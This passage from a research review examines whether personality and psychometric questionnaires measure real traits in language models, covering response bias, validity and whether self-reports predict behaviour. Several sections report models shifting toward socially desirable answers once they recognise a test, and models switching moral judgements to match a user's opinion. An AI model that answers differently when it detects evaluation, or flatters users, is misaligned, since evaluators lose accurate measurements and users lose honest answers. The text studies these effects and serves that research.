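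Studies of yes-or-no questions have also failed to find a uniform habit of agreeing. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), Braun asked models 37,975 variations of questions about legal texts and found a lean towards "No" in English, the opposite of human acquiescence. The same paper reports that the lean differs between models and that current models, including reasoning models, still have extreme leanings. An earlier study by Tjuatja and colleagues found no consistent human-like biases, but Braun points out that only 176 of its questions tested acquiescence.

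Another possible cause is that the models could not decline an item. Meyer and colleagues told them to give exactly one of the permitted answers, and software prevented the open models from giving any other. If a model gives the same number whenever an item does not apply to it, the method counts this as response bias. It is a bias in the statistical sense, but it might be much weaker on items that make sense for a chatbot. The researchers also say that human tests may be invalid for models, and that models could still have stable dispositions that other tests would reveal.

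Their design has other limits. They included no base models, treated each model as one respondent in its default state, with no personas, and ran everything at a temperature of zero. They don't expect random sampling to change much, because the effects are large, but they did not test this. The ten proprietary models answered the personality items on 15 April 2026 and the risk items on 27 May. The researchers consider ten models too few to support separate statistical conclusions. In one of the gambling tasks, the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed problems also differ in whether they involve gains or losses, so a real difference in how a model treats losses could be mistaken for a response bias.

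A researcher could reverse the answer scale for half the items, chosen at random, so that 5 means "strongly agree" for some and "strongly disagree" for the rest. A model that tends to answer 5 regardless of content would then give contradictory answers, even on a questionnaire with no reverse-keyed items. Reversing the scale for every item does not help, because all the answers still lean the same way. Nobody seems to have tried this simple remedy on these tests.

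### Answering to look good

A respondent trying to make a good impression will agree that it makes friends easily but disagree that it insults people, whereas one that agrees with everything will agree with both statements. Psychologists call the first pattern social desirability. In Big Five inventories, the desirable scores are low for neuroticism and high for the other four traits.

Balanced keying does not correct for a model's tendency to choose the desirable answer. Suppose a model with this tendency averages 4.2 on the forward-keyed agreeableness items and 1.8 on the reverse-keyed ones. The estimates from Meyer and colleagues are then 3 + 2.4/2 = 4.2 for the trait and 6.0/2 − 3 = 0 for the bias, so the model appears very agreeable and free of response bias. If all models have this tendency equally, their trait scores rise together and the variation between them stays the same. If some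 have it more strongly than others, the trait variance grows and the share attributed to bias falls. The 10 to 19 percent of variation that Meyer and colleagues do not attribute to response bias may therefore include differences in how strongly models favor the desirable answer.

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, tested for this by giving models a 100-item Big Five inventory in batches of 1 to 20 items, each in a new conversation. A batch of twenty items gives a model much more evidence of what the test is for than a single item does. GPT-4's scores moved in the desirable direction on all five traits as the batches grew.

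| Trait | One item at a time | Twenty items at a time | Size of change, in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 |

The average change was 1.20 standard deviations, which would take a person from the middle of the population to a score higher than about 88 percent of people. When the number of items went from one to ten, the shift was 1.06 for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.48 for GPT-3.5 and 0.18 for Llama 2.

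The researchers checked whether the models recognised the test by showing them five random items and asking where the items came from. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for PaLM 2 and 45 percent for GPT-3.5. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five survey shifted its answer to a single item about as much as showing it five items together. This is the best evidence that recognising the test matters, because GPT-4 still saw only one item.

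It is less clear from the experiment why recognition changes the answers. When GPT-4 saw one item at a time, its scores on four of the five traits were within about 0.3 points of the midpoint. Its scores would also fall there if it often gave neutral answers to questions that do not apply to a chatbot. Seeing more of the questionnaire might then prompt it to play an ordinary, pleasant respondent, since its training favours pleasant characters. In that case its one-item answers would be no more honest than the others, but the experiment would produce the same scores either way.

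Acquiescence explains only part of the shift. When the researchers reworded every item to be forward-keyed, it was 1.15 standard deviations, and when they made every item reverse-keyed, it was 0.54. If a habit of agreeing adds as much to the first figure as it subtracts from the second, the shift without that habit would be the average of the two, about 0.85. This is only a rough calculation, because adding a negation to an item can change more than its direction. Paraphrasing the items, shuffling them and changing the temperature made little difference. (The paper dates all the experiments to August–December 2023, which cannot be right for every model, since the name of the Claude 3 Opus version contains the date 29 February 2024.)

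Newer models can shift their answers in the same way. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) tested nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model answered as 50 personas with known Big Five levels, once as honestly as possible and once to make the best impression. With ordinary rating scales, the second instruction moved every trait in the desirable direction for every model, about as much as it does in people. Because the models were told to look good, this experiment does not show how much they do it unprompted.

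Okada and colleagues also tried a different format. They paired almost equally desirable items from different traits, so that a tendency to pick desirable answers would favor neither item much. The model had to choose which item described the persona better and rate by how much. The shift became much smaller for every model, though it was still noticeable in some. The scores matched the personas' known traits somewhat less well, but most correlations stayed at .50 or above. Some of that loss may have occurred because thirty comparisons give less information than the sixty separate ratings they replaced.

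Scores from ordinary runs only partly fit this account. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports averages over 20 runs. GPT-5 scored 4.69 on conscientiousness, against a human average of 3.55, and 2.11 on neuroticism, against 3.04. But it scored 3.10 on extraversion, slightly below the human average of 3.18, while GPT-3.5 scored 3.78. Extraversion is also desirable, so a general bias toward desirable answers should have raised GPT-5's score there too. Something else must be lowering it, perhaps the many items about social life.

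A person's desirable answer is a distortion if it differs from how they behave. Developers, however, train assistants to be considerate and calm, so a model that describes itself that way might be describing itself accurately. A questionnaire alone cannot show whether it is, because the honest answer and the flattering one would be the same.

### Models that know the test

*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found that 21 models could accurately recall items from four widely used inventories in English, apply the scoring rules, and adjust their answers to reach a requested score. The models therefore have the information needed to produce almost any profile on these tests, but this does not show that they use it when they simply answer the items. Salecha and colleagues found a similar shift toward desirable answers with paraphrased items, so a model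 does not need the exact published wording to give such answers, though it could still recognise what kind of test it was taking.

Familiarity with the questionnaires may also account for some of the lower bias measured in proprietary and other stronger models. A model that has learned that "talkative" and "quiet" belong to opposite ends of one scale can answer both items coherently, which lowers its measured response bias whether or not it has a stable trait. Meyer and colleagues found a larger average bias on the risk instruments (.51) than on the personality scales (.30), and suggest that models may have seen more text about personality tests. One could test the effect of familiarity by writing new items with balanced keying and checking whether the bias increases.

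### Screening out inconsistent respondents

Clinical psychologists have long had patients who answer tests carelessly or misleadingly. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a test of 567 true-or-false statements used in assessing mental illness, includes validity scales to detect such answers. The TRIN scale counts pairs of opposite statements to which the respondent gave the same answer, and the VRIN scale counts pairs of items with contradictory answers of any kind. The L and K scales detect people who present themselves as implausibly virtuous or well adjusted. Clinicians do not interpret a profile that fails these checks.

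In *MindShift*, Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025) applied the same procedure to language models, having each model answer as 100 everyday personas, with one statement per request. Falcon-7B Instruct answered "true" 96 percent of the time, so it failed the TRIN check and the researchers excluded it. They treated a model's results as untrustworthy if its VRIN score was above 80, the usual limit for people. Among the models below that limit, most alphas were around .8, similar to those for people, but alphas began to decline at VRIN scores of about 60.

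The researchers also added a description of a psychological trait to each persona, such as pessimism about one's own prospects, and checked whether the matching score changed. For large post-trained models from the Qwen-2 and Llama 3 families, a strong description raised the score in 98 to 100 percent of cases, and an opposite description lowered it in 95 to 97 percent. A model that always answered "true" could not produce these changes, so the answers must depend on the content of the statements.

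This does not contradict Meyer and colleagues, who tested models without personas. A detailed description indicates which answers fit, and differences between descriptions can easily affect the answers more than a fixed tendency to choose one option. Without a description, that tendency may account for most of the differences between models. The success of the persona tests therefore supports using questionnaires to check how well a model plays a role, but it is weak evidence that questionnaires measure the model's default character.

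A response bias can also produce scores that look like signs of a disorder. *MindShift* reports scores on a scale where 50 is the average for the tested models and 10 points are one standard deviation. Falcon-7B Instruct scored 62 for anger, 62 for cynicism and 64 for antisocial practices, while the version without instruction tuning scored between 51 and 53. A respondent who says "true" to nearly everything would get similarly high scores on any scale where "true" usually counts as a symptom. Vasiliuk and colleagues had excluded the model for answering this way, but they still list its scores and suggest that instruction tuning made the Falcon models' traits more pronounced.

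The human limits may also not mean the same thing for models. The researchers converted the scores using averages from language models, because models and people differ so much. If they did this for VRIN as well, a score of 80 is three standard deviations above the average model, so a group of models could pass even if most of them answered inconsistently. The conversion also makes the L and K scales hard to interpret. Llama 2 7B Chat scored 67 on L and 64 on K, so it presented itself as more virtuous than most of the other models did, but not necessarily more virtuous than a typical person would.

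Screening individual models is still better than averaging over all of them. Any researcher who has the item answers can do it by calculating F and R for each model. But removing only the worst cases isn't enough. When Meyer and colleagues left out the five models that gave constant answers, the other 51 still differed mainly in response bias. A stricter cutoff might leave a group whose differences mostly reflect traits, but it could also leave very few models to compare.

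## Whether the questionnaires measure the same traits in models as in people

Psychologists who want to use an inventory with a new population have to show that it still measures the same traits. They begin with content validity, usually by asking experts to judge whether each item suits both the trait and the new respondents. For example, agreeing with "I make my bed every morning" may be a fair sign of conscientiousness in adults who live at home, but not in hospital patients whose nurses make the beds.

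The next check is the factor structure, which Sühr and colleagues describe as part of the standard procedure for transferring a test. Exploratory factor analysis identifies groups of items whose answers rise and fall together, without specifying the groups in advance. Confirmatory factor analysis starts from the expected groups and measures how far the correlations between the actual answers differ from those the groups imply.

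The scores should also agree with other evidence. Two extraversion scales should put the same people in roughly the same order (convergent validity), and each should agree less with scales for other traits (discriminant validity). Scores should relate to other measures as theory predicts. For example, agreeable people should report less aggression (criterion validity).

All of these checks except the judgement of the items depend on correlations across respondents. Some studies count characters as the respondents, while others count runs or whole models, so they can reach opposite conclusions without contradicting one another.

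### The strongest positive result

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) makes the best case that the questionnaires work. A peer-reviewed version appeared in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. The researchers tested 18 models, six base models and 12 with post-training. Each model took two Big Five inventories, with 300 and 44 items, and 11 tests of related matters such as mood, aggression, values and creativity.

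To simulate varied respondents with one model, the researchers put a short biography before every item and told the model to answer in a way that matched it. They combined 50 biographies with five ways of introducing the item and five wordings of the answer scale, which gave 1,250 simulated respondents per model. They presented each item separately and recorded the answer option to which the model gave the highest probability.

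The table shows some of the results. The middle column is the average correlation between the two inventories' scores for the same trait. The last column is that average minus the average absolute correlation between different traits. The researchers required a difference of at least .40.

| Model | Same trait, two inventories | Advantage over different traits |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B (base) | .05 | −.24 |
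| Flan-PaLM 62B (post-trained PaLM) | .87 | .41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | .90 | .51 |
| Llama 2 70B (base) | .00 | −.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | .82 | .39 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | .28 | .09 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | .80 | .40 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .84 | .28 |
| GPT-4o | .90 | .48 |

Five of the 12 post-trained models reached the .40 threshold, and two more, Llama 2-Chat 70B and GPT-4o mini, just missed it. None of the base models came close. Internal consistency was also higher in the post-trained models. For Flan-PaLM 62B it averaged in the mid to high .90s, while alpha for the base version ranged from −.55 to .67.

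Larger post-trained models also did well on the criterion tests. For instance, Flan-PaLM 540B's conscientiousness scores correlated with valuing achievement (.74) and valuing conformity (.73), and both correlations also exist in people.

Discriminant validity is the weakest part of this evidence. GPT-3.5's scores for the same trait correlate at .84, which is .28 higher than the average correlation between its scores for different traits. That average is therefore about .56, and GPT-4o's is about .42. The Big Five correlate only weakly in people, so the models' characters seem to have an overall tendency, perhaps towards being likeable or unlikeable, on top of five separate traits. Factor analysis could have shown how many traits the answers distinguish, but the researchers report only an exploratory analysis of structure, in an appendix.

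They also tried to set the traits with prompts built from 104 adjectives, such as "talkative" and "irresponsible", at nine levels of intensity. In 11 of 12 models, the scores followed the requested levels closely, with average rank correlations of at least .80. Flan-PaLM 540B's median score moved by 3.67 of a possible 4 points between the lowest and highest levels.

The largest model in each family then wrote social media posts under the same prompts, and separate software estimated personality from the posts. Those estimates correlated with the questionnaire scores at .67 on average, compared with .38 in an earlier study of people. But the prompts named the trait and pushed it to extremes, which would make almost any two measures of it agree, while the people in the earlier study differed only as much as people ordinarily do.

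### What the personas contribute

Some of the 50 biographies describe personality outright. One reads "I'm usually very shy. I have trouble getting along with family", and another "People notice how organized I am". Others mention little more than a beard, a farm and a truck. When a biography describes a shy person, a capable model gives that person a low extraversion score on both inventories, as it should.

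The correlations describe these characters because the model's own average does not affect them. Adding half a point to GPT-4o's extraversion score for every character on both inventories would make GPT-4o look more outgoing but leave all the correlations unchanged. The study could therefore have found the same reliability and validity whatever GPT-4o's default character was like, or if it had none.

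GPT-4o mini's measured reliability depends heavily on whether it is given personas. Serapio-García and colleagues rate its reliability as excellent. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) tested 11 models, first with personas and then with a grid of parameter settings instead. With personas, the average alphas for the Big Five were .79 to .86, which matched the values for people. With the grid, GPT-4o mini's alpha was about 0 on every trait, because alpha depends on differences between respondents and the model's answers hardly varied across settings.

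This also helps explain why the base models failed. Post-training teaches a model to follow instructions, and "answer as this person would" is an instruction. Serapio-García and colleagues similarly suggest that whatever makes models better at following instructions and understanding language also helps them emulate personality.

A model can do this well because it has learned how human traits relate to each other. *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models* reports that the Big Five can be recovered, without a questionnaire, from the probabilities that models assign to words describing people. Models may also have learned the tests themselves. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* found that models' training included the 44-item inventory that Serapio-García and colleagues used, so agreement between that inventory and the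 longer one is not wholly independent evidence.

None of this is a problem for researchers who want a model to simulate a varied group of survey respondents or customers. The study gives them good evidence that larger post-trained models can keep a character consistent across hundreds of questions, but it is not evidence that a chatbot's own extraversion score is valid.

### Repeated runs of one model

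Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs through the Lens of Latent Variables*, tested models without personas. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo to fill in two questionnaires 401 times each, at temperatures drawn at random between 0 and 1, and compared the usable responses with those of 365 people in the UK. The first questionnaire, the HEXACO-60, measures six traits, including honesty-humility. The second measures dark traits with 42 items, such as "I enjoy seeing people hurt".

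GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items on every run, which ruled out factor analysis. The other two models' answers on dark traits varied, but the items had too little in common for the researchers to look for factors. Assistants may reject nearly all statements that express dark traits, leaving only stray exceptions to analyse. Unfamiliarity with the test may also have contributed, because it came out in December 2021, after the two models' training data ended.

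On the HEXACO-60, the expected six-trait structure fit people's answers only moderately well. Fitting it to GPT-3.5's answers produced correlations between traits that were larger than 1, which is impossible, and fitting it to GPT-4's answers never reached a solution. An exploratory analysis of people's answers then sorted the items into seven groups, made up mostly of items that belong together in theory. GPT-4's answers also produced seven groups and GPT-3.5's produced five, but the items were not grouped as they were for people.

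Peereboom and colleagues conclude that the questionnaires do not validly measure similar traits in these models, and that the traits may not exist in them. The results support the first conclusion better than the second, because the differences between repeated runs of one model are mainly random. If one person filled out 401 forms in an afternoon, the answers would probably not show six traits either, even if that person were highly conscientious.

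The researchers acknowledge that no test can be validated on a single individual, and they treat each model as a population. Under that assumption, the trait structure found in people is missing from the models' answers. If a model is more like an individual, repeated runs can't show whether it has the trait.

### Comparing 244 models

To find out whether a questionnaire measures differences between models, researchers have to test many models and treat each as one respondent. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) tested 244 models from 49 families. An earlier paper by the same group, *LLMs Aren't Human* (2026), compared models' responses to personality tests with six defining characteristics of personality and found that the models fully met none of them.

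The researchers first assessed the content validity of five candidate Big Five inventories, a step most studies of models skip. Items written for people were inadequate, but items adapted for language models could reach an adequate level. The researchers then gave the inventory that did best to all 244 models.

Even with better items, the test did not work in models as it does in people. Differences between models accounted for only 3 percent of the total variance in scores. Four of the five traits were also nearly indistinguishable. They correlated with one another at .92 or more, and a correlation of .92 means that two traits share about 85 percent of their variance.

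Zierahn and colleagues also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The tuned versions scored higher on socially desirable traits, which could account for part of the collapse. Suppose every base model in a sample scored 3.2 on each desirable trait and every assistant scored 4.0. The traits would correlate perfectly across the whole sample, even though the assistants' scores alone would show no relationship between them. A tendency to choose high numbers could have a similar effect if most items were forward-keyed. Meyer and colleagues found that tendency in a sample with no base models.

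The finding is still a serious problem for anyone who ranks models on the Big Five. A table with five columns appears to give five separate facts about each model. If four of the columns nearly repeat one another, a model that ranks first on conscientiousness will probably also rank near the top on three other traits, and that agreement adds no support for the ranking.

### Dimensions found in the models' own answers

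Models' answers may have structure even when they don't show human traits. Cross-cultural psychologists distinguish between importing a test from another group and building one from the new group's own responses. Several researchers have tried the second approach with language models. For example, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports five factors in models' answers to a questionnaire built for them, one of which is verbosity.

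Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 human questionnaires on subjects including personality, anxiety, empathy, values and thinking styles. A follow-up paper reports 1,411 items, though the current version of the analysis keeps 1,354. The researchers presented each item separately, and the basic prompt did not specify who the respondent was supposed to be.

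The researchers set aside the human scoring keys. For each questionnaire, they used factor analysis, or a related method, to find the main pattern in the models' answers, and scored each model on that pattern. They then standardised the scores from all 45 questionnaires and looked for patterns across them. A single dimension accounted for 47.1 percent of the variation between models, and the next accounted for 12.0 percent. Thirty-two of the questionnaires correlated with the main dimension at more than .50, so tests with very different names separated the models in much the same way.

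They call it the Pinocchio dimension, because it partly reflects how readily a model describes itself as having experiences. One piece of evidence comes from asking the models to answer again as a typical human. For each item i, the researchers calculated

πᵢ = variance between models answering normally / variance between models answering as a human

For example, five models might rate a statement about hearing an inner voice 1, 1, 2, 5 and 5 when answering normally, and 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5 when answering as a human. The variances are 3.36 and 0.16, a ratio of 21. The models give similar answers about people but different answers about themselves. The real items with the highest ratios include ones on imagery, inner speech and empathy. When the researchers gave such items more weight in scoring the models, the scores correlated at .86 with the main dimension.

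The dimension reflects more than experience. Three psychology interns who did not know the hypothesis rated what each of 300 items implied about a respondent, and 289 of these items could be matched to the models' results. Items about inner life tended to lie towards one end of the dimension (a standardised coefficient of .23), while socially desirable items tended more strongly towards the other (−.41). Together, the six rated properties explained 22 percent of the differences between items. The paper's original title called the "phenomenality of experience" the primary axis of differences between models. The revised title drops that phrase, and the revised text treats experience as only part of the explanation, which fits these results better.

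Models from the same company can score very differently. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, a gap of nearly two-thirds of the full range of scores (−10.34 to 8.05). Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro were even further apart, at 5.52 and −7.54. Plisiecki and colleagues say that a high score shows what a model will state about itself, not that it has any experiences.

### One dimension becomes two

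When members of the same team reanalysed those answers, the main dimension split in two. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026) calls the two parts Scale A and Scale B. Scale A covers things that developers tend to train assistants not to say about themselves, such as feeling overwhelmed, losing control of emotions, having flaws or wanting power. Scale B covers a more acceptable inner life, including warmth, enjoyment, absorption, inner dialogue and a sense of meaning.

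A split found by searching through old data might be due to chance, so the researchers wrote new items and tested for it again. They made three forms of the questionnaire, one with the original items, one with paraphrases and one with different examples of the same themes. Among the 41 original models still available, scores for the same scale on different forms correlated at .84, compared with .27 for different scales. Scores on the original items correlated at .93 with scores from eight months earlier.

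This is better evidence than a high alpha because the forms shared no sentences, but it does not rule out a shared habit of agreeing with items regardless of their content. Only four of the 24 items on each scale are reverse-keyed, and the raw scores correlated at about .6 with a measure of that habit. In a later sample, the correlation between A and B fell from .36 to .03 after the researchers adjusted for it. Some of what looked like one broad dimension may therefore have been a tendency to agree.

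Models with low scores on scale A could give answers expressing distress when simulating a human, but tended not to when answering normally. On distress items scored from 0 to 1, the lowest quarter averaged .19 when answering normally and .47 when simulating a human. The highest quarter scored .54 and .58.

### Where the self-descriptions come from

Plisiecki and colleagues then gave the new questionnaire to 206 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and got enough valid answers to score 183. The sample included 67 pairs, each consisting of a base model and the same model after post-training. Both models in a pair have the same pretraining, so differences between them should come from post-training.

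Scale B rose in 62 of the 67 pairs, by an average of .20. On a five-point scale this would be a rise of 0.8 points, almost enough to move a neutral answer to agreement. The average change was positive at all 11 organisations that made the models. This suggests that the warm, engaged self-description comes largely from post-training, and that developers train it in, whether or not they mean to.

Scale A rose by only .04 on average, but individual models changed a lot in both directions. One Qwen model with 35 billion parameters fell from .47 to .08, while a 30-billion-parameter model from the previous generation went up. Size made almost no difference among base models (a correlation of .11), but larger post-trained models tended to score lower (−.42). Developers may train their most capable models more strictly in this respect. The researchers noticed the link with size only during the analysis,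 so they say it needs confirmation on new models.

In model families that release their intermediate versions, the big changes on scale A happened during supervised fine-tuning, when the model learns from example replies. But base models were already somewhat more reluctant to attribute distress to themselves than to a simulated person, by .09 on average.

The base model and the assistant in each pair were tested in different formats, which is an important weakness of the comparison. Base models can't follow a chat format, so the researchers gave them plain text and allowed only the numbers on the answer scale. The assistants received the questions as chat messages and could write anything, including a refusal. The rise of .20 on scale B therefore combines the effects of post-training and format. Testing the assistants again in the base models' format would show how much of the rise remains.

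Part of the contrast between the scales' averages could also arise without two separate training processes, if post-training makes models more inclined both to agree and to give desirable answers. Both tendencies would raise scores on scale B. On scale A they would offset each other, because most of its items describe undesirable things, so the average might hardly change. This would not explain why larger assistants score lower on A, a result that held after the researchers controlled for the tendency to agree.

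Plisiecki and colleagues checked whether the scales work the same way before and after post-training. On scale B, the items were related to the scale about equally strongly in base models and assistants. On scale A, the relationship was weaker in base models, where alpha was .62, compared with .87 in assistants. By the standard psychologists apply to two groups of people, comparing a base model with an assistant is reasonable on scale B but doubtful on scale A.

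### Distinct profiles and small differences

Zierahn and colleagues found little variation between models, but other studies report clear differences. *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models* (Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou, 2025) reports significant differences among six models on four of the Big Five traits. Shao and colleagues found significant differences among nine models on 19 of 20 dimensions. They could also identify a model from its pattern of answers and non-answers, and two runs of the same model were much more alike than runs of two different models.

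These findings are compatible, because a difference can be easy to detect and still be small. Suppose the models' average scores on a trait have a standard deviation of 0.05 points, and repeated runs of one model under one prompt have a standard deviation of 0.02. The share of the variance that lies between models is then

0.05² / (0.05² + 0.02²) = 86 percent

A handful of runs would be enough to tell many of the models apart. Now suppose the analysis also includes variation from other sources, such as different items or prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The share becomes

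0.05² / (0.05² + 0.02² + 0.3²) = 3 percent

The models differ from each other by exactly as much as before. The numbers in this example are invented, and the real studies also used different models and questionnaires, but the example shows why a percentage means little unless we know what it is a percentage of. Three of the most striking figures in this research have different denominators.

| Study | Result | What the percentage is a share of |
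|---|---|---|
| Zierahn and colleagues | 3% lies between models | all the variation in scores |
| Plisiecki and colleagues, 50 models | 47.1% lies along one dimension | variation between models, after standardising each questionnaire |
| Meyer and colleagues | 81–90% comes from response bias | variation between models on the Big Five |

Standardising gives the scores on every questionnaire the same spread, however small the original differences were. One dimension can therefore account for almost half of the variation between models even if that variation is only a small part of the total.

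How much models appear to differ also depends on which models and tests a study uses. In the study by Shao and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly the same profile, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and its Lite version differed widely. A sample with many closely related models like the Claude pair would show less variation than one with few. Some of the largest differences were in dominance and opposition to equality, which Big Five inventories don't measure directly, and many of these differences involved a single model, Kimi-K2.

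Most of the nine models scored high on openness, conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability, and low on dominance and cruelty. Shao and colleagues attribute this to the way developers train assistants, which is consistent with Zierahn and colleagues' finding that scores shifted towards desirable traits after instruction tuning. Models that share this broad pattern can still differ consistently in the details.

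A model may be recognisable from its answers even if they don't reflect a personality trait. A stable preference for high numbers or a habit of declining questions about parties would help identify it. To find out whether the answers also reflect a trait, researchers would need to give many assistants adapted items with balanced keying, repeat the test under several prompts, and report how much of the variation comes from the model, the prompt, the item and the run.

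## Whether scores predict what models do

If a questionnaire score describes a lasting disposition, it should help predict behaviour outside the questionnaire. Testing this on a language model means scoring its answers, then observing how it behaves in a separate conversation that contains none of them.

Even in people, personality scores only weakly predict specific behaviours. According to the human studies cited in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, a broad trait rarely correlates above about .20 with any one behaviour, so it usually accounts for no more than about 4 percent of the variation. People's stated intentions to do a particular thing correlate more strongly with what they do, at about .47. A model whose extraversion score barely predicts its next decision may therefore be no different from a person in that respect.

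Weak links are also hard to detect. A researcher needs about 190 respondents to have an 80 percent chance of finding a correlation of .20 at the usual level of significance, and none of the studies below tested more than 25 models. Some researchers compare many runs of one model to see whether it gives in more often on runs where it scores higher on agreeableness. Others compare different models to see whether those with higher agreeableness scores give in more often. A score could predict behavior in one kind of comparison but not the other.

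### Broad traits and behaviour

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 post-trained models a Big Five inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, the ability to control oneself and pursue goals. The models ranged from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each one answered 27 times, under three system prompts, three temperatures and three random seeds, and then did four tasks adapted from psychology:

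- In a card game, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over. Good cards earned points and bad ones lost them, so turning over more cards meant taking more risk.
- In a test of implicit bias, it matched words for two social groups, such as typically Black and typically white names, with words such as "good" and "bad".
- In a test of honesty, it answered factual questions and rated its confidence twice. The researchers compared the first rating with the model's accuracy and with the second rating, which gave two measures.
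- In a test of conformity, it judged a moral dilemma, then saw the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion. The researchers recorded whether it switched sides.

The researchers used studies of people to predict the direction of the link between most pairs of trait and task. For instance, agreeable people conform more, and people with good self-regulation take fewer risks. In the models, about 24 percent of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant, and only 52 percent of those went in the expected direction, compared with the 50 percent that guessing would give.

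If scores and behaviour were unrelated and the runs were independent, only about 5 percent of the links should have been significant. Some scores may therefore help predict behaviour, but in directions a psychologist would not expect. A reversed link would still be useful if it held in new runs. The tests could also overstate the significance of these links, because 27 runs of one model are not 27 separate respondents.

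Larger models did somewhat better. The direction matched the human direction in 64 percent of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 percent for GPT-4o and 82 percent for Qwen3 235B, but only the last result was clearly above chance. With 12 models, there is about a one in four chance that at least one would look clearly above chance through luck alone.

The model-by-model figures are also limited because they depend on a model's scores changing from run to run, and Han and colleagues found that Big Five scores varied 40 percent less in post-trained models than in base models. A model that described itself as agreeable and behaved agreeably on every run would show no link between the two, because neither measure would vary. These results are good evidence that small changes in a model's score don't predict changes in its behaviour, but weaker evidence that the model has no steady dispositions.

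### What persona prompts change

Persona prompts get round the lack of variation by deliberately changing the scores. Han and colleagues told the models to be agreeable or to have strong self-regulation, using three styles of prompt from earlier research. They then checked whether they could tell from the questionnaire answers, or from the models' behaviour, that a model had been given a persona.

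Questionnaire scores clearly showed whether the agreeable persona was present. In a typical result, a rise of one standard deviation in the agreeableness score multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 50, while the same rise in conformity multiplied them by 1.03, a negligible change. Under one of the three prompt styles, the persona had a significant effect on conformity, but a much smaller one than on the questionnaire scores. The self-regulation persona had no significant effect on risk-taking under any of the three.

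Serapio-García and colleagues, by contrast, found that persona prompts changed the personality that software detected in social media posts written by the model. The two results are compatible, since a prompt that asks for a warm character can easily make a post sound warmer without changing how many cards the model turns over. If a company gives its chatbot a persona and its questionnaire scores change, the change is therefore poor evidence that the chatbot will make different decisions.

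### Asking about one particular behaviour

Much of the same team then considered whether the Big Five had been the wrong questionnaire. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues used questions based on the theory of planned behaviour. According to this theory, what people do depends largely on their intentions, which depend on their attitude to the behaviour, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have.

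The new questions name the behaviour and the situation. A Big Five item might ask whether respondents see themselves as cautious, while a new question asks whether they intend to turn cards over carefully in this game. The researchers gave 11 models both kinds of question and versions of the same four tasks. In the first experiment, the questionnaire and the task were in one conversation, so the model's answers were in its context while it did the task.

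The specific questions predicted behaviour about as well as they do in people. The average correlation within a model was .40 without the implicit bias task and .25 with it. Big Five scores predicted almost nothing. In each of the other three tasks, even the better of the two chosen traits correlated with behaviour at only .06 to .07. Of 88 combinations of model, task and trait, three were significant, when chance alone would produce about four, and only one of the three went in the expected direction.

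This is the best positive result for self-report in these studies, but it depends heavily on the model. The average correlation was .75 for Claude Haiku 4.5, .72 for Qwen3 235B, and −.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which tended to do the opposite of what it had endorsed.

### When the answers stay in the conversation

A questionnaire left in the conversation can cause the behaviour it seems to predict, just as a model's earlier answers can influence its later ones. For example, if a model has just agreed that it should defer to others when unsure, deferring becomes a more natural continuation when a user disagrees with it.

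Kocielnik and colleagues tested for this by moving the task to a new conversation, with the same temperature, seed and system prompt.

| Task | Correlation in one conversation | Correlation in separate conversations | Match between the model's behaviour in the two set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Conformity | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Card game | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

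For conformity, the link between answers and behaviour disappeared. The models' questionnaire answers were still fairly similar in the two set-ups (a correlation of .59), but their behaviour was not (−.02). The change was therefore mainly in how the models behaved once the questionnaire was gone, as one would expect if the questionnaire had been influencing them. An auditor who asked a chatbot about flattery and tested it in the same conversation could conclude that its answers were trustworthy, even though they would not predict its behaviour in the next conversation.

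Most of the link for honesty remained. The card game result is hard to interpret because the link was already weak and the drop was not significant. Of the 11 models, only Claude Haiku 4.5 (.65) and Llama 3.3 70B (.66) kept a clearly positive correlation overall. The correlation for Qwen3 235B, the exception in the earlier study, fell from .72 to −.14.

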